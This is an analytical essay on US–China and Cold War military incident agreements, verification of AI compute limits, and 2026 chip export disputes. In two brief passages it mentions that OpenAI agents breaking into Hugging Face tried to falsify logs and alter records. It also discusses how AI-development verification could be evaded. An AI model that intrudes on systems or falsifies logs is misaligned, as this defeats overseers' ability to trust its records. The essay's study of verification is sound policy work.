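Even so, the agreement remained in force after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the collapse of the Soviet Union. In 2012 American and Russian delegations met in Washington to mark its fortieth anniversary (Winkler, 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). The reviews sometimes lapsed for several years, but officers met in Newport, Rhode Island, in July 2017, three years after Russia annexed Crimea. A U.S. Navy statement on the following year's review lists Russian interceptions of American aircraft among the subjects the officers discuss.

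Interceptions continued despite talks about them. In November 2017, four months after the Newport meeting, a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol plane over the Black Sea.

### The rules between the United States and China

The first US–China agreement of this kind, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998, established regular meetings on safety at sea but set no rules of behaviour. At a special meeting in Guam in September 2001, officers discussed the collision near Hainan that April.

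In April 2014, navies from around the western Pacific, including the American and Chinese ones, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a non-binding set of signals and safe practices. That November, the American and Chinese defence ministries announced memoranda on giving notice of major military activities and on behaviour when their ships meet. A later supplement covers aircraft. Officers were to assess the year's incidents at the meetings created in 1998. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* describes the arrangements as ambiguous and voluntary.

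Their results were much worse than those of the 1972 agreement, although their content is similar. Thomas Shugart of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out in *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) that all these texts rely heavily on the same international collision rules and signals.

The US Pacific Fleet counted 18 unsafe or unprofessional encounters with Chinese forces from 2016 to late 2018 and only one with Russian forces, according to *US Navy has had 18 unsafe or unprofessional encounters with China*, a CNN report carried by WRAL. These figures understate Russian encounters with the US Navy because Russian pilots mostly approached American ships in the Baltic and Black seas, outside the Pacific Fleet's area.

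Risky interceptions in the air later rose sharply. The US Department of Defense's *2023 CMPR Fact Sheet* (2023) reports more than 180 "coercive and risky" Chinese interceptions of American aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023. Pentagon official Ely Ratner said this was more than in the previous decade. According to an account of his briefing on the website of the US Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing, Chinese pilots had manoeuvred recklessly, released flares or approached too fast or too close, and the total was nearly 300 when the aircraft of allies and partners were included.

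These are American figures, and "coercive" is a judgement about motive. As with the Cold War counts, nobody has published the number of encounters that took place safely. The Pentagon released footage of some of the interceptions, so outsiders can judge those themselves.

After Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled military dialogues with the United States, including the maritime meetings under the 1998 agreement and talks between theatre commanders and between defence policy officials. At Woodside in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts. The two countries' top officers spoke the following month, for the first time in over a year, and the maritime meetings resumed in April 2024. The suspension cannot explain all of the dangerous flying, because the Pentagon's count begins almost a year earlier, but it left officers without a regular meeting to discuss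 the cases. American and Soviet officers, by contrast, kept meeting through the worst years of the early 1980s.

### Why similar rules did less

The main reason is that China objects to the patrols themselves. A country has special economic rights in the sea up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. The United States holds that foreign militaries may sail, fly and gather intelligence there, while China regards American reconnaissance in that zone as a threat to its security. Pedrozo considers these two readings of the law impossible to reconcile. The Soviet Union largely shared the American view because it wanted its own ships to operate across the world's oceans, including near American coasts.

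Safer encounters would make the patrols easier to continue, as would a dependable crisis line. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Lives Are at Risk’*, the Pentagon believes the interceptions are a centrally directed campaign to make the United States change how it operates. If so, dangerous flying is a policy, and better training or clearer signals will not stop it. China's territorial claims add to the problem, since after an incident in disputed waters each side is likely to think the other had no right to interfere there.

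The 1972 agreement was also written on the assumption that the harassment came from navies, and agreements between navies do not bind fishing boats and freighters. On 8 March 2009, three Chinese government vessels, only one of them from the navy, directed two cargo ships against the Impeccable, an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. The cargo ships tried to snag the Impeccable's towed sonar cable, then stopped in front of it and forced it into an emergency halt.

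Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer who helped negotiate the 1998 agreement, used such cases to argue against signing a version of the 1972 US-Soviet agreement with China. He also thought it would give an inferior Chinese navy undeserved prestige. That argument is much weaker now, because China had no aircraft carrier in service when he wrote and now has three. His points about the law of the sea and civilian vessels still apply.

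The rules may have prevented worse encounters. China and India had agreements restricting weapons along their disputed border. Deadly clashes still occurred from 2020 onwards, but the soldiers fought with fists and clubs instead of guns, and Shugart thinks more might have died without the agreements. There is no similar evidence for the US–China rules, because nobody knows how the same pilots would have flown without them.

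### Proposals for autonomous systems

Crewed ships and aircraft have human judgment as a safeguard, without needing an agreement to provide it. A captain told, in effect, to "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war" can work out what to do when something unexpected happens, but an uncrewed vessel follows its program even when the program no longer makes sense. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre make this argument in *AI and International Stability* (CNAS, 2021), which proposes an international autonomous incidents agreement.

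Horowitz and Scharre propose an agreement that would regulate how military drones behave in the air and at sea, especially where rival forces meet. Governments would share information about planned deployments in disputed areas and consult through military channels, possibly a hotline, when something went wrong. Horowitz and Scharre point out that a government will not show a rival its drone's code, but the rival can watch what the drone does. An agreement that regulates movement is therefore much easier to check than one that covers software.

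One approach is to choose rules that each side has a reason to follow even if nobody enforces them. For example, a government could announce that its drones will never fire first but will fire back. If the other side believes this, it has a good reason not to shoot. If both governments adopt the rule, neither side's drones should start a fight. The main weakness is that the software may wrongly detect an attack. A drone that mistakes a flare for a missile will fire first even though it is following the rule.

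The report also discusses marking drones with paint, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous they are. Fighter pilots already do something similar when they tip a wing to show the missiles underneath. Seeing the missiles confirms that the aircraft is armed, but a light that means "autonomous" doesn't prove anything about the drone's software. Many drones also switch between remote control and autonomy during a flight, so even an accurate label could become outdated.

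Governments could also keep autonomous systems out of some areas, such as airliner routes or contested waters. Airliner routes would be easier. Contested waters are where an accident would be most dangerous, but a government may fear that keeping its drones away will look like giving up its claim.

Shugart turned the idea into a sequence of steps for the United States and China. Washington and its allies would first declare rules for their own uncrewed vehicles. Washington would then negotiate small additions to the existing US–China memoranda, and only later a fuller agreement. That agreement would include shared radio frequencies so that crews can talk to whoever is operating a drone, and would ban blinding a drone's navigation sensors and carrying nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. He also recommended a signal to show that an operator has lost control of a drone, which would help a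 nearby captain decide whether a strange manoeuvre is a threat.

Apart from the nuclear ban, Shugart would let either side suspend these measures at any time. That makes them easier to sign but weak in a crisis, when he accepts that governments might set them aside. He thinks they would be most useful in ordinary times, when they could prevent an accident that starts a crisis.

Other writers have taken up the idea. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* summarises an article arguing that governments should act while military AI is still taking shape. Horowitz (2026) returned to the proposal in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. He suggests building on the US–China maritime talks to create a forum for sharing information about the deployment of military systems that use machine learning.

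Little work has gone into these proposals so far. The charity Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether an agreement was feasible, and CNAS held a workshop for officials, military officers and AI companies. According to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, one participant believed that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than on all previous days combined.

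### Do the conditions of 1972 hold for drones?

Under the 1972 agreement, crews on both sides could see an encounter and bring evidence of it to the annual review. Much of this carries over to drones. Shugart says an observer can check a drone's position, speed, markings and broadcasts, and sometimes its weapons. An observer usually cannot tell whether a person is steering the drone, how it is programmed to react if something comes too close, or even which country owns it. Underwater drones are even harder to see, and the United States kept encounters between submarines out of the 1972 agreement.

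The annual review could work well for drones, and perhaps better than for ships in one respect. Engineers can correct a faulty program in every drone that uses it, whereas a navy that disciplines a reckless captain may still see other captains repeat his mistake. Until the program is corrected, however, all of those drones may make the same error. The officers at the review would need engineers with them, and the manufacturer might not want a foreign navy to learn how its software works.

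The biggest change is in what each side risks in an encounter. Warships are few and expensive, and both crews could drown in a collision, so sailors on each side had a personal interest in the rules. Drones have no crew, and many are cheap. In March 2023, a Russian fighter interfered with an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea and then collided with it, and the drone crashed. Shugart doubts that any agreement would have prevented this. The Russian pilot risked his own life, but no American life was at stake. That probably made it easier for Washington to limit its response to protests, and it may also have made the harassment more tempting.

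A sensible first rule would be that a drone always gives way to a crewed ship or aircraft, because only the crewed side has lives at risk. The rule would be simple to program and to observe, and it would protect sailors and pilots in both militaries. It would not resolve China's objection to American patrols, and Beijing may object more if cheap drones allow the United States to patrol its coast more often.

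### Software agents on networks

AI agents that work inside computer networks also meet the other side's systems at close range, so one can ask what the 1972 duties would mean for them. A rough translation looks like this:

| Duty in 1972 | For a drone | For a software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Keep clear of the other side's ships | Keep clear, and give way to anything with a crew | Stay out of listed systems, such as hospitals and nuclear command |
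| Use agreed signals | Broadcast position, and signal any loss of control | Identify its operator to the owner of the network |
| Do not simulate attacks | Do not make attack runs or aim weapons | Do not plant code that could disable a system |
| Give notice of dangerous exercises | Give notice of drone exercises | Give notice of large tests that could reach outside networks |
| Report through attachés and review yearly | Do the same, with sensor records | Report through the incident channel and review with company engineers |

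The drone column mostly extends existing practice. The rules in the last column are harder to apply because network encounters are seldom visible, so nobody would have the equivalent of a photograph showing two ships too close together. An agent can also alter the records, as OpenAI's agents tried to do at Hugging Face.

Signals fail for a different reason. A warship flies its country's flag, but an intelligence service wants the agent it sends into a network to go undetected, and would never agree to identify itself. The 1972 agreement got round a similar difficulty by allowing surveillance from a safe distance. The equivalent on a network would be to let agents read files but not change or delete anything. But an agent with enough access to read a power company's control settings may also be able to change them, and the company cannot tell which the agent's operator intends.

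Professional peers are also harder to find, because officers who run secret cyber operations do not meet their opponents to compare logs. Engineers at AI companies are more like the sailors of 1972, since they share technical terms and want to know why an agent misbehaved. They could review accidents involving commercial agents if their governments allowed it and the companies could protect their secrets. The review would have to exclude state intrusions, much as the 1972 agreement excluded submarines.

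The United States and China are more equally exposed to attack on computer networks than off the Chinese coast, since both have hospitals, banks and power grids that an AI agent could damage. This supports agreeing on a short list of forbidden targets. Victims would notice if an agent shut one of them down, but proving whose agent it was would be difficult.

Some incidents could involve both ships and networks. Anthony and colleagues note that intruders can now break into a warship's digital systems, a risk that did not exist when the Americans and Soviets negotiated their agreement. If an agent corrupted a destroyer's navigation data and the ship then hit a Chinese frigate, the collision would look like bad seamanship or a deliberate ramming. Photographs and charts would show which ship had turned, but the officers at the review would need the destroyer's computer records to learn why, and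 the US Navy would be very reluctant to hand them over.

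## Why rivals keep or break limits they cannot inspect

Few of the agreements described so far let one government inspect the other. Neither American nor Chinese officials can examine the software in the other country's nuclear command posts. Governments still keep some promises that nobody can check, usually because they would gain little by cheating or would be worse off if the agreement collapsed. A simple model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, shows how these reasons combine.

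### The compliance condition

Suppose two governments have an agreement and decide again each year whether to keep it. Four quantities matter:

- *g* is what a government gains by cheating for one year.
- *q* is the probability that its rival detects the cheating that year.
- *L* is what the government loses in each later year if the agreement ends.
- *d*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to next year compared with this year.

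Detection ends the agreement for good, so a government that cheats and gets caught loses *L* next year, *L* the year after, and so on. Because it gives less weight to each later year, those losses are worth *dL* + *d*²*L* + *d*³*L* + … today, which adds up to *dL* ÷ (1 − *d*). It suffers them only if its rival detects the cheating, so the expected loss is *q* times that sum. The government does better by complying if the gain is no larger than the expected loss:

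*g* ≤ *d* × *q* × *L* ÷ (1 − *d*)

The same condition applies to a government that plans to cheat until its rival notices, because it faces the same comparison every year. *L* has to be a net figure because, once the agreement ends, both governments can openly do what they had promised not to do.

Let *d* be 0.9, so that next year counts nine-tenths as much as this year, and let *L* be 1. The right-hand side is then 9*q*. The gains in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured them, but they show how quickly the need for detection grows.

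| Agreement | Gain from a year's cheating (*g*) | Detection rate needed (*q*) |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Pledge that humans decide on nuclear launch | 0.2 | About 0.02 |
| Cap on AI training | 5 | About 0.56 |
| The same cap, if a lead in AI is worth twice as much | 10 | No rate is high enough |

A government gains almost nothing by ignoring a hotline, and the caller notices at once, so a hotline agreement needs no inspection. China's unanswered calls fit the model because Beijing saw little benefit in a dependable military line, which made *L* small.

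The launch pledge needs about a one-in-45 chance each year that a violation is detected. Spies, defectors and careless remarks might provide that without inspectors. A government that would never let a machine make the launch decision has a *g* of zero and will keep the pledge even if nobody can detect a violation.

Secretly exceeding a training cap could bring a government a lead in AI worth five years of the agreement's benefits. To deter this, its rival would need a more than 50% chance of catching the cheating each year. If the lead were worth ten years of benefits, even certain detection would not deter the government, because it would gain more from one year of cheating than it could lose afterwards.

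These results depend heavily on *d*. A government that expects the AI race to end within a few years has less reason to care about an agreement's later benefits. If *d* falls to 0.5, the condition becomes *g* ≤ *q*. The launch pledge then needs a detection rate of at least 0.2, and no detection rate is high enough to sustain the training cap.

The model leaves out misreading. Suppose that each year there is a probability *f* that a rival wrongly accuses an honest government and ends the agreement. The condition becomes:

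*g* ≤ *d* × (*q* − *f*) × *L* ÷ (1 − *d*(1 − *f*))

A government now has less to lose by cheating, because a false accusation will probably end the agreement eventually even if it complies. With *d* at 0.9, *L* at 1 and an average of one false accusation every ten years, the largest gain from cheating at which certain detection still deters it falls from 9 to about 4.3. The training cap then fails even if the rival catches every real breach.

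The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker. In practice a ministry or a company may cheat without the leader's knowledge, and a leader may abandon a useful agreement to please voters.

Finally, the model assumes that the game continues. If a year of cheating gave one country such a lead in AI that its rival could no longer punish it, the cheater would never face the future losses that are supposed to deter it. People who believe that the winner of the AI race takes everything expect this kind of game, so the condition gives them no reason to think the limits would hold.

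### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets and other intellectual property through computer networks to give its companies a competitive advantage, according to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015). Such theft was profitable, and neither government could inspect the other for it. The agreement created no inspection rights, but each side promised timely answers when the other asked for help with malicious cyber activity. Senior officials would meet twice a year to review those answers, and a hotline would deal with disputes about them.

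Companies and security firms could often detect an intrusion, but proving a breach of the agreement was harder. Investigators had to show that a government had ordered or knowingly supported the theft, and that it meant to help its companies. According to the White House transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama acknowledged that Xi could not guarantee the behaviour of every one of China's 1.3 billion people, but said he expected Xi to show that the government was not sponsoring the thefts.

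Much of what China stood to lose came from a penalty that Washington had created. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with stealing trade secrets. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions for serious hacking, and newspapers later reported that his administration was preparing to use it against Chinese companies and individuals. Nine days before the agreement he called the alleged thefts "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*.

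According to Segal and Laskai in *A New Old Threat*, Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, a senior Communist Party official, to negotiate because sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first summit in Washington. In the model's terms, the threat of sanctions raised *L*. Obama kept the threat in place after the deal and told reporters that the question now was, "are words followed by actions?"

The best-known evidence on that question comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye, which examined 72 groups that it believed were based in China or supported Chinese interests. It found 262 successful intrusions since early 2013, 182 of them into American networks. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* reported that the monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage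 Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers had concluded that China appeared to be keeping its promise.

FireEye itself gave the agreement much less credit. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents announced it. FireEye attributed the decline to Xi's military reforms, his crackdown on officials who used state resources for their own ends, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and pressure from the US government. It also saw a drop shortly before Xi's visit, which Beijing may have arranged to avoid embarrassment.

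Judging by the monthly figures, the agreement may still have helped. The count fell by at least 30 between April 2014 and July 2015 and by at least 35 more in the next ten months, so about half of the decline came just before the agreement or after it. Some of that later decline may not be real, because FireEye published its report only weeks after the last month it covered and could not count intrusions that were still undiscovered. Segal and Laskai note that Chinese hackers may also have become harder to trace.

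The timing of the early decline also leaves its cause unclear. The decline began at about the time American prosecutors charged the army officers, and a threat of punishment can change behaviour before anyone signs an agreement. But China was reorganising its cyber forces in the same months, which could also have caused the decline.

The intrusions did not stop either. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 groups broke into company networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. One gathered files on navigation software at an American technology company, apparently to copy them. Such software has civilian and military uses, and the agreement did not prohibit spying for national security. Even with good evidence of who took the files, an investigator might not have been able to say whether China had violated the agreement.

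By late 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken the agreement. Reuters reported that Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was "well beyond the bounds" of it, although he added that attacks had dropped dramatically since 2015. Bloomberg reported him saying that China's behaviour had worsened over the previous year.

That December the United States charged two men it linked to China's Ministry of State Security. Prosecutors said the men had broken into firms that store other companies' data, and so gained access to those firms' clients in at least a dozen countries. Rosenstein said in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers* that the alleged activity violated the 2015 commitment. No court had tested the allegations.

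Segal and Laskai give two possible reasons for the renewed thefts. Beijing may have planned all along to move commercial spying from the army's conspicuous hackers to more skilled ones in the Ministry of State Security. In the model, that would reduce *q*. Alternatively, once the Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese technology companies, Beijing may have decided it had little to gain from honouring the agreement. That would reduce *L*, because a government that expects punishment whatever it does has less reason to comply.

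If falling *L* was the main reason, AI guardrails face the same danger. Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, new tariffs or chip restrictions could reduce what either government would lose by dropping an AI promise. The danger is smaller for promises that governments give up little by keeping. Commercial hacking was profitable, so it was likely to resume once the penalty weakened, but a government angry about tariffs gains nothing by automating its nuclear launches.

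### Biological weapons after 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had a much worse record. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no formal verification system, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes. A British draft had included on-site inspection and a ban on research, but the United States and the Soviet Union left both out of the final text, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). In late 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme.

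The Soviet biological weapons programme grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production facilities. Some belonged to the defence, agriculture and health ministries, and others to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. At least seven or eight plants were kept ready for wartime, and together they could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

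Western governments knew little about the Soviet biological weapons program. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who describe American intelligence from the 1970s as "meager and often of dubious value". A plant that makes vaccines can look much like one that grows germs for weapons. When anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, Moscow blamed tainted meat, and foreign governments could not prove that the anthrax had come from a military laboratory.

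Far better evidence arrived in October 1989, when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials then pressed the Soviet leadership to end the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but repeatedly denied that it existed. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but left the officials who ran it in their posts. Russia also agreed that year to allow visits to its military laboratories, but talks on how to arrange them ended in 1996 without success. The three main laboratories were still closed to visitors when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

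The lack of inspectors explains only part of this failure, since the programme continued after the defector revealed it. *L* was also close to zero. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, and did not want to make them again, so a threat to leave the treaty would not have been credible. A government that suspects a breach can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The first such request came from Russia in October 2022 and concerned laboratories in Ukraine. The Council found the evidence unconvincing and voted against an investigation, according to Lentzos's *Biological weapon allegations*.

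The United States destroyed its biological weapons while the Soviet Union built more, although both had signed the same text and neither could inspect the other. They differed in *g*, because American leaders had decided they could do without the weapons and Soviet leaders evidently wanted them. Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not establish why the Soviet leaders did.

A mistaken belief that the United States was cheating may also have contributed to the Soviet violation. Before the signing, American agencies fed Soviet intelligence false reports that the United States still had a secret programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought these reports may have strengthened the Soviet belief. A government that believes its rival has already broken an agreement has less reason to keep it. But Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, concluded that the deception did not influence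 the decision to violate the convention.

Like the convention, the launch pledge has no inspectors, so it depends on *g* staying small. If fear of a sudden strike on its leaders raised a government's *g* from 0.2 to 3, the detection rate needed would rise from about 0.02 to 0.33, and spies could hardly guarantee that rate for secret software. An automatic system deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, so a government that built one for deterrence would have a reason to reveal it, which helps the pledge. But a government that wanted only to be sure of retaliating could keep the system secret.

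### What a rival can see of AI

For an AI agreement, *q* depends on what the limit covers. Hardware is the easiest part to see. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common type for AI work, draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a site with 100,000 of them needs nearly 130 megawatts, excluding cooling. Satellites can photograph the site's substations and cooling equipment. The United States and the Soviet Union checked their arms limits of the 1970s in a similar way, by using satellites to count missile silos.

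Smaller sites are much easier to hide. A thousand of the same chips need about 1.3 megawatts, which is no more than many factories use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that detecting secret data centres looks difficult and recommends tracking the chips instead. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and later check that it is where its owner says it is.

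This would work better for future chips than for existing ones. Companies have already installed millions of AI chips without any such record, and China is building up its own chip production. American export controls also give Chinese companies that have obtained restricted chips a good reason to hide them, but a cap on training would require those companies to declare them.

Inspectors who know where a chip is still do not know whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of verification that address this. Some use features of the chips themselves, some use separate equipment in the data centre, and others rely on people. Several of the methods are simple in principle:

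- A chip can produce a signed record of the work it has done, which inspectors compare with what the operator declared.
- Devices on the network cables can measure traffic between chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, a pattern that differs from most other work.
- Power sensors can show roughly how much computing took place, so that an operator cannot leave a large job out of its records.
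- Inspectors can choose a small part of the declared work at random, run it again on a computer they trust, and see whether the results match.
- Employees can report violations, with protection if they do.

If an operator has falsified 5% of its records, sixteen random checks would find at least one false record about 56% of the time, which is the detection rate that the training cap needed in the table. Forty-five checks would do so about 90% of the time. But inspectors can sample only chips that the government has declared, so these checks would not detect forbidden training on hidden chips.

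Methods that rely on people cover some of that gap, because hidden chips still need engineers. A laboratory director, not a satellite, exposed the Soviet programme to the West. But that happened 17 years after the convention was signed, and a training run may take only a few months.

Re-running work is also difficult in practice because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors have to distinguish rounding differences from false reports. They also need access to data that companies regard as secret. American and Chinese companies would each fear that the other country's inspectors might steal their models. Inspectors could use equipment that reveals only whether the records match, but both governments would first have to trust it.

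Models are far harder to monitor than chips. A trained model is a set of numbers called weights, and a trillion weights at two bytes each fit on a pocket-sized two-terabyte drive. A government that promised to delete a dangerous model could easily keep a copy. Research is even harder to monitor, because a better training method may exist only as a few pages of code or an idea in a researcher's memory. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to check limits on research, and warns that its findings could help evaders and that others could misuse verification tools.

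Military software is the least promising case for inspection, because a military could replace a program the day after inspectors read it. Governments are unlikely to let inspectors read the code for nuclear command systems at all, because a rival that had read it might learn how to disable those systems.

Advances in AI could also weaken verification methods that work today. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cautions that verification that withstands highly capable AI may be very difficult to build. The agents that broke into Hugging Face have already tried to falsify logs, and a government that wanted to cheat could use better systems to do the same. Tampering with a power sensor or a sealed chip would be harder, because someone would usually need physical access to it.

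### Which limits could join the guardrails

Better verification would raise *q* but leave *L* unchanged. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats verification and enforcement together, and the Soviet case shows why both are necessary. Two governments that wanted to cap training would need inspectors in each other's data centres and a penalty large enough to matter. Agreeing to both would move them from the limited-guardrail state to a treaty.

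Limits could hold without inspection where cheating gains little or where a rival would notice it anyway. For example, the two countries could agree to notify each other of their largest new data centres. Each side could check the other's list against satellite pictures, so a government would gain little by leaving out a building. The lists would not show what the chips were doing, but they might prevent one side from mistaking an ordinary commercial project for a secret military one.

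Each country could also partly check whether the other was keeping an agreement to test powerful models before release. Once a company has released a model, the other country's experts can usually get access and try it. If they found that it readily helped users break into banks, they would have reason to doubt that anyone had tested it properly. They could not check models that a company or a military keeps for its own use. Those may be the more capable ones, so the agreement should not claim to cover them.

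The short list of forbidden network targets, such as hospitals, is a harder case. Suppose victims notice an attack 90% of the time and identify the attacker in 30% of those cases. Then *q* is 0.27, which under the earlier assumptions is enough to deter any attack that gains the attacker less than about 2.4. Disabling a foreign hospital in peacetime probably gains a government less than that. Planting hidden code in a power grid for use in a future war may gain it much more, and the victim may not find the code for years. A ban on attacking the listed systems could therefore hold while a ban on secretly preparing to attack them fails.

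## What the agreements leave unconstrained

Governments can keep a limit without inspection mainly when they give up little by doing so, so the limits the United States and China have agreed on leave out most of what they are competing over. None of the agreements they had reached by early December 2026 slows AI development, settles who may use which chips, protects a model from theft, rules out a deliberate attack or binds a private company. The two governments quarreled most openly over chips, in the same week as the Shenzhen summit.

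### The chip rule of November 2026

American export rules already barred the most advanced AI chips from China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres abroad, many of which were in Southeast Asia. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that overseas rental would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 and smuggled chips another 7%, according to NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*.

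On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department moved to close this route. Its new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s.

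A site with so few chips would be hard to spot by satellite, so the rule relies on paperwork. Exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers and their owners, and must treat a refusal to provide information as a warning sign. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if a data centre later starts renting them to Chinese companies. Operators that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Chinese companies may still rent computing power in the United States, or use it anywhere for systems that recommend products and videos.

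The rule took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. BIS (2026), the export-control bureau that issued the rule, said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Bessent runs the Treasury and also leads the American side of the AI dialogue, so his department was restricting China's computing power while preparing to discuss AI safety with China. He also said that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips, in the same CNBC interview in which he described the understanding on military decisions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

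Beijing did not accept that the two subjects were separate. Its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to what the two sides had agreed (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said America's best AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

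China could have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire on 27 November. Instead it extended the suspension to 27 January, which The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) describes as an effort to protect the trade truce. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, noted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that the extension lasts only two months and that China has kept its wider system of export controls. By the end of November, Washington had announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, and Beijing had put export controls on some advanced robots, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*.

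If Bessent's account is right, the chip dispute therefore did not stop the presidents from reaching an understanding about human control. It may, however, have disrupted the November session of the AI dialogue. A general statement is easier to protect from a dispute than a working meeting is, because officials can postpone a meeting without publicly retracting anything.

### The pace of development

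Neither government wants an agreement that slows AI. On 19 November, the day he spoke of "minimum guardrails", Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "anything to control and stifle SI" (Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026)).

Prominent Chinese experts also rejected a slowdown. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, had written essays saying that they were uneasy about the speed of progress and that their companies had recently slowed internal development. Gao Wen, the laboratory director who advises the Chinese government, responded at the Hong Kong forum that "development is paramount". Gong Ke said that evidence and market forces, not powerful people with vested interests, should set the pace, The Free Press Journal reported. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules and innovation coexist.

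Gong may have conceded more than intended with this comparison. An aircraft maker cannot sell a new model until regulators have certified it, which can take years. Comparable rules for AI would slow some releases even if no regulator set out to slow the industry.

Only companies deliberately slowed down that year, and Altman said that doing so had been a real competitive disadvantage. A laboratory that slows down alone lets its rivals catch up. An agreement between governments could spread the burden, but each government would have to believe that the other was slowing its own laboratories, and most of the laboratories' work is hard to inspect.

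### Theft, copying and attack

The AI agreements do not mention theft. The 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets should in principle cover AI models, but American officials had declared it broken by 2018. The US Treasury has since imposed sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups and investors over alleged theft of trade secrets. China's Commerce Ministry said on 1 December that the allegations had no factual basis, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*.

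Copying models would be difficult to restrict even in a new agreement. A developer with ordinary user accounts can put millions of questions to a rival's model and train its own model on the answers, without breaking into the rival's systems. This method is called distillation. American companies see large-scale distillation as theft if it breaks their terms of use, but developers everywhere use distillation legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. If the two governments pledged not to steal models, they would still argue about which practices count as stealing.

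Washington's November rule, meanwhile, removed a licence requirement for exporting certain model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The requirement was part of a Biden-era rule that the government never enforced. It would have restrained companies that wanted to send models abroad, but it could not have prevented theft.

The agreements do not cover deliberate attacks because neither government wants to give up the option or reveal its preparations. The incident channel is for accidents, and the human-control pledges concern who makes a decision. Either president could order an AI system to disable the other country's power grid without breaking the Lima pledge or the Shenzhen understanding, as long as a human gave the order.

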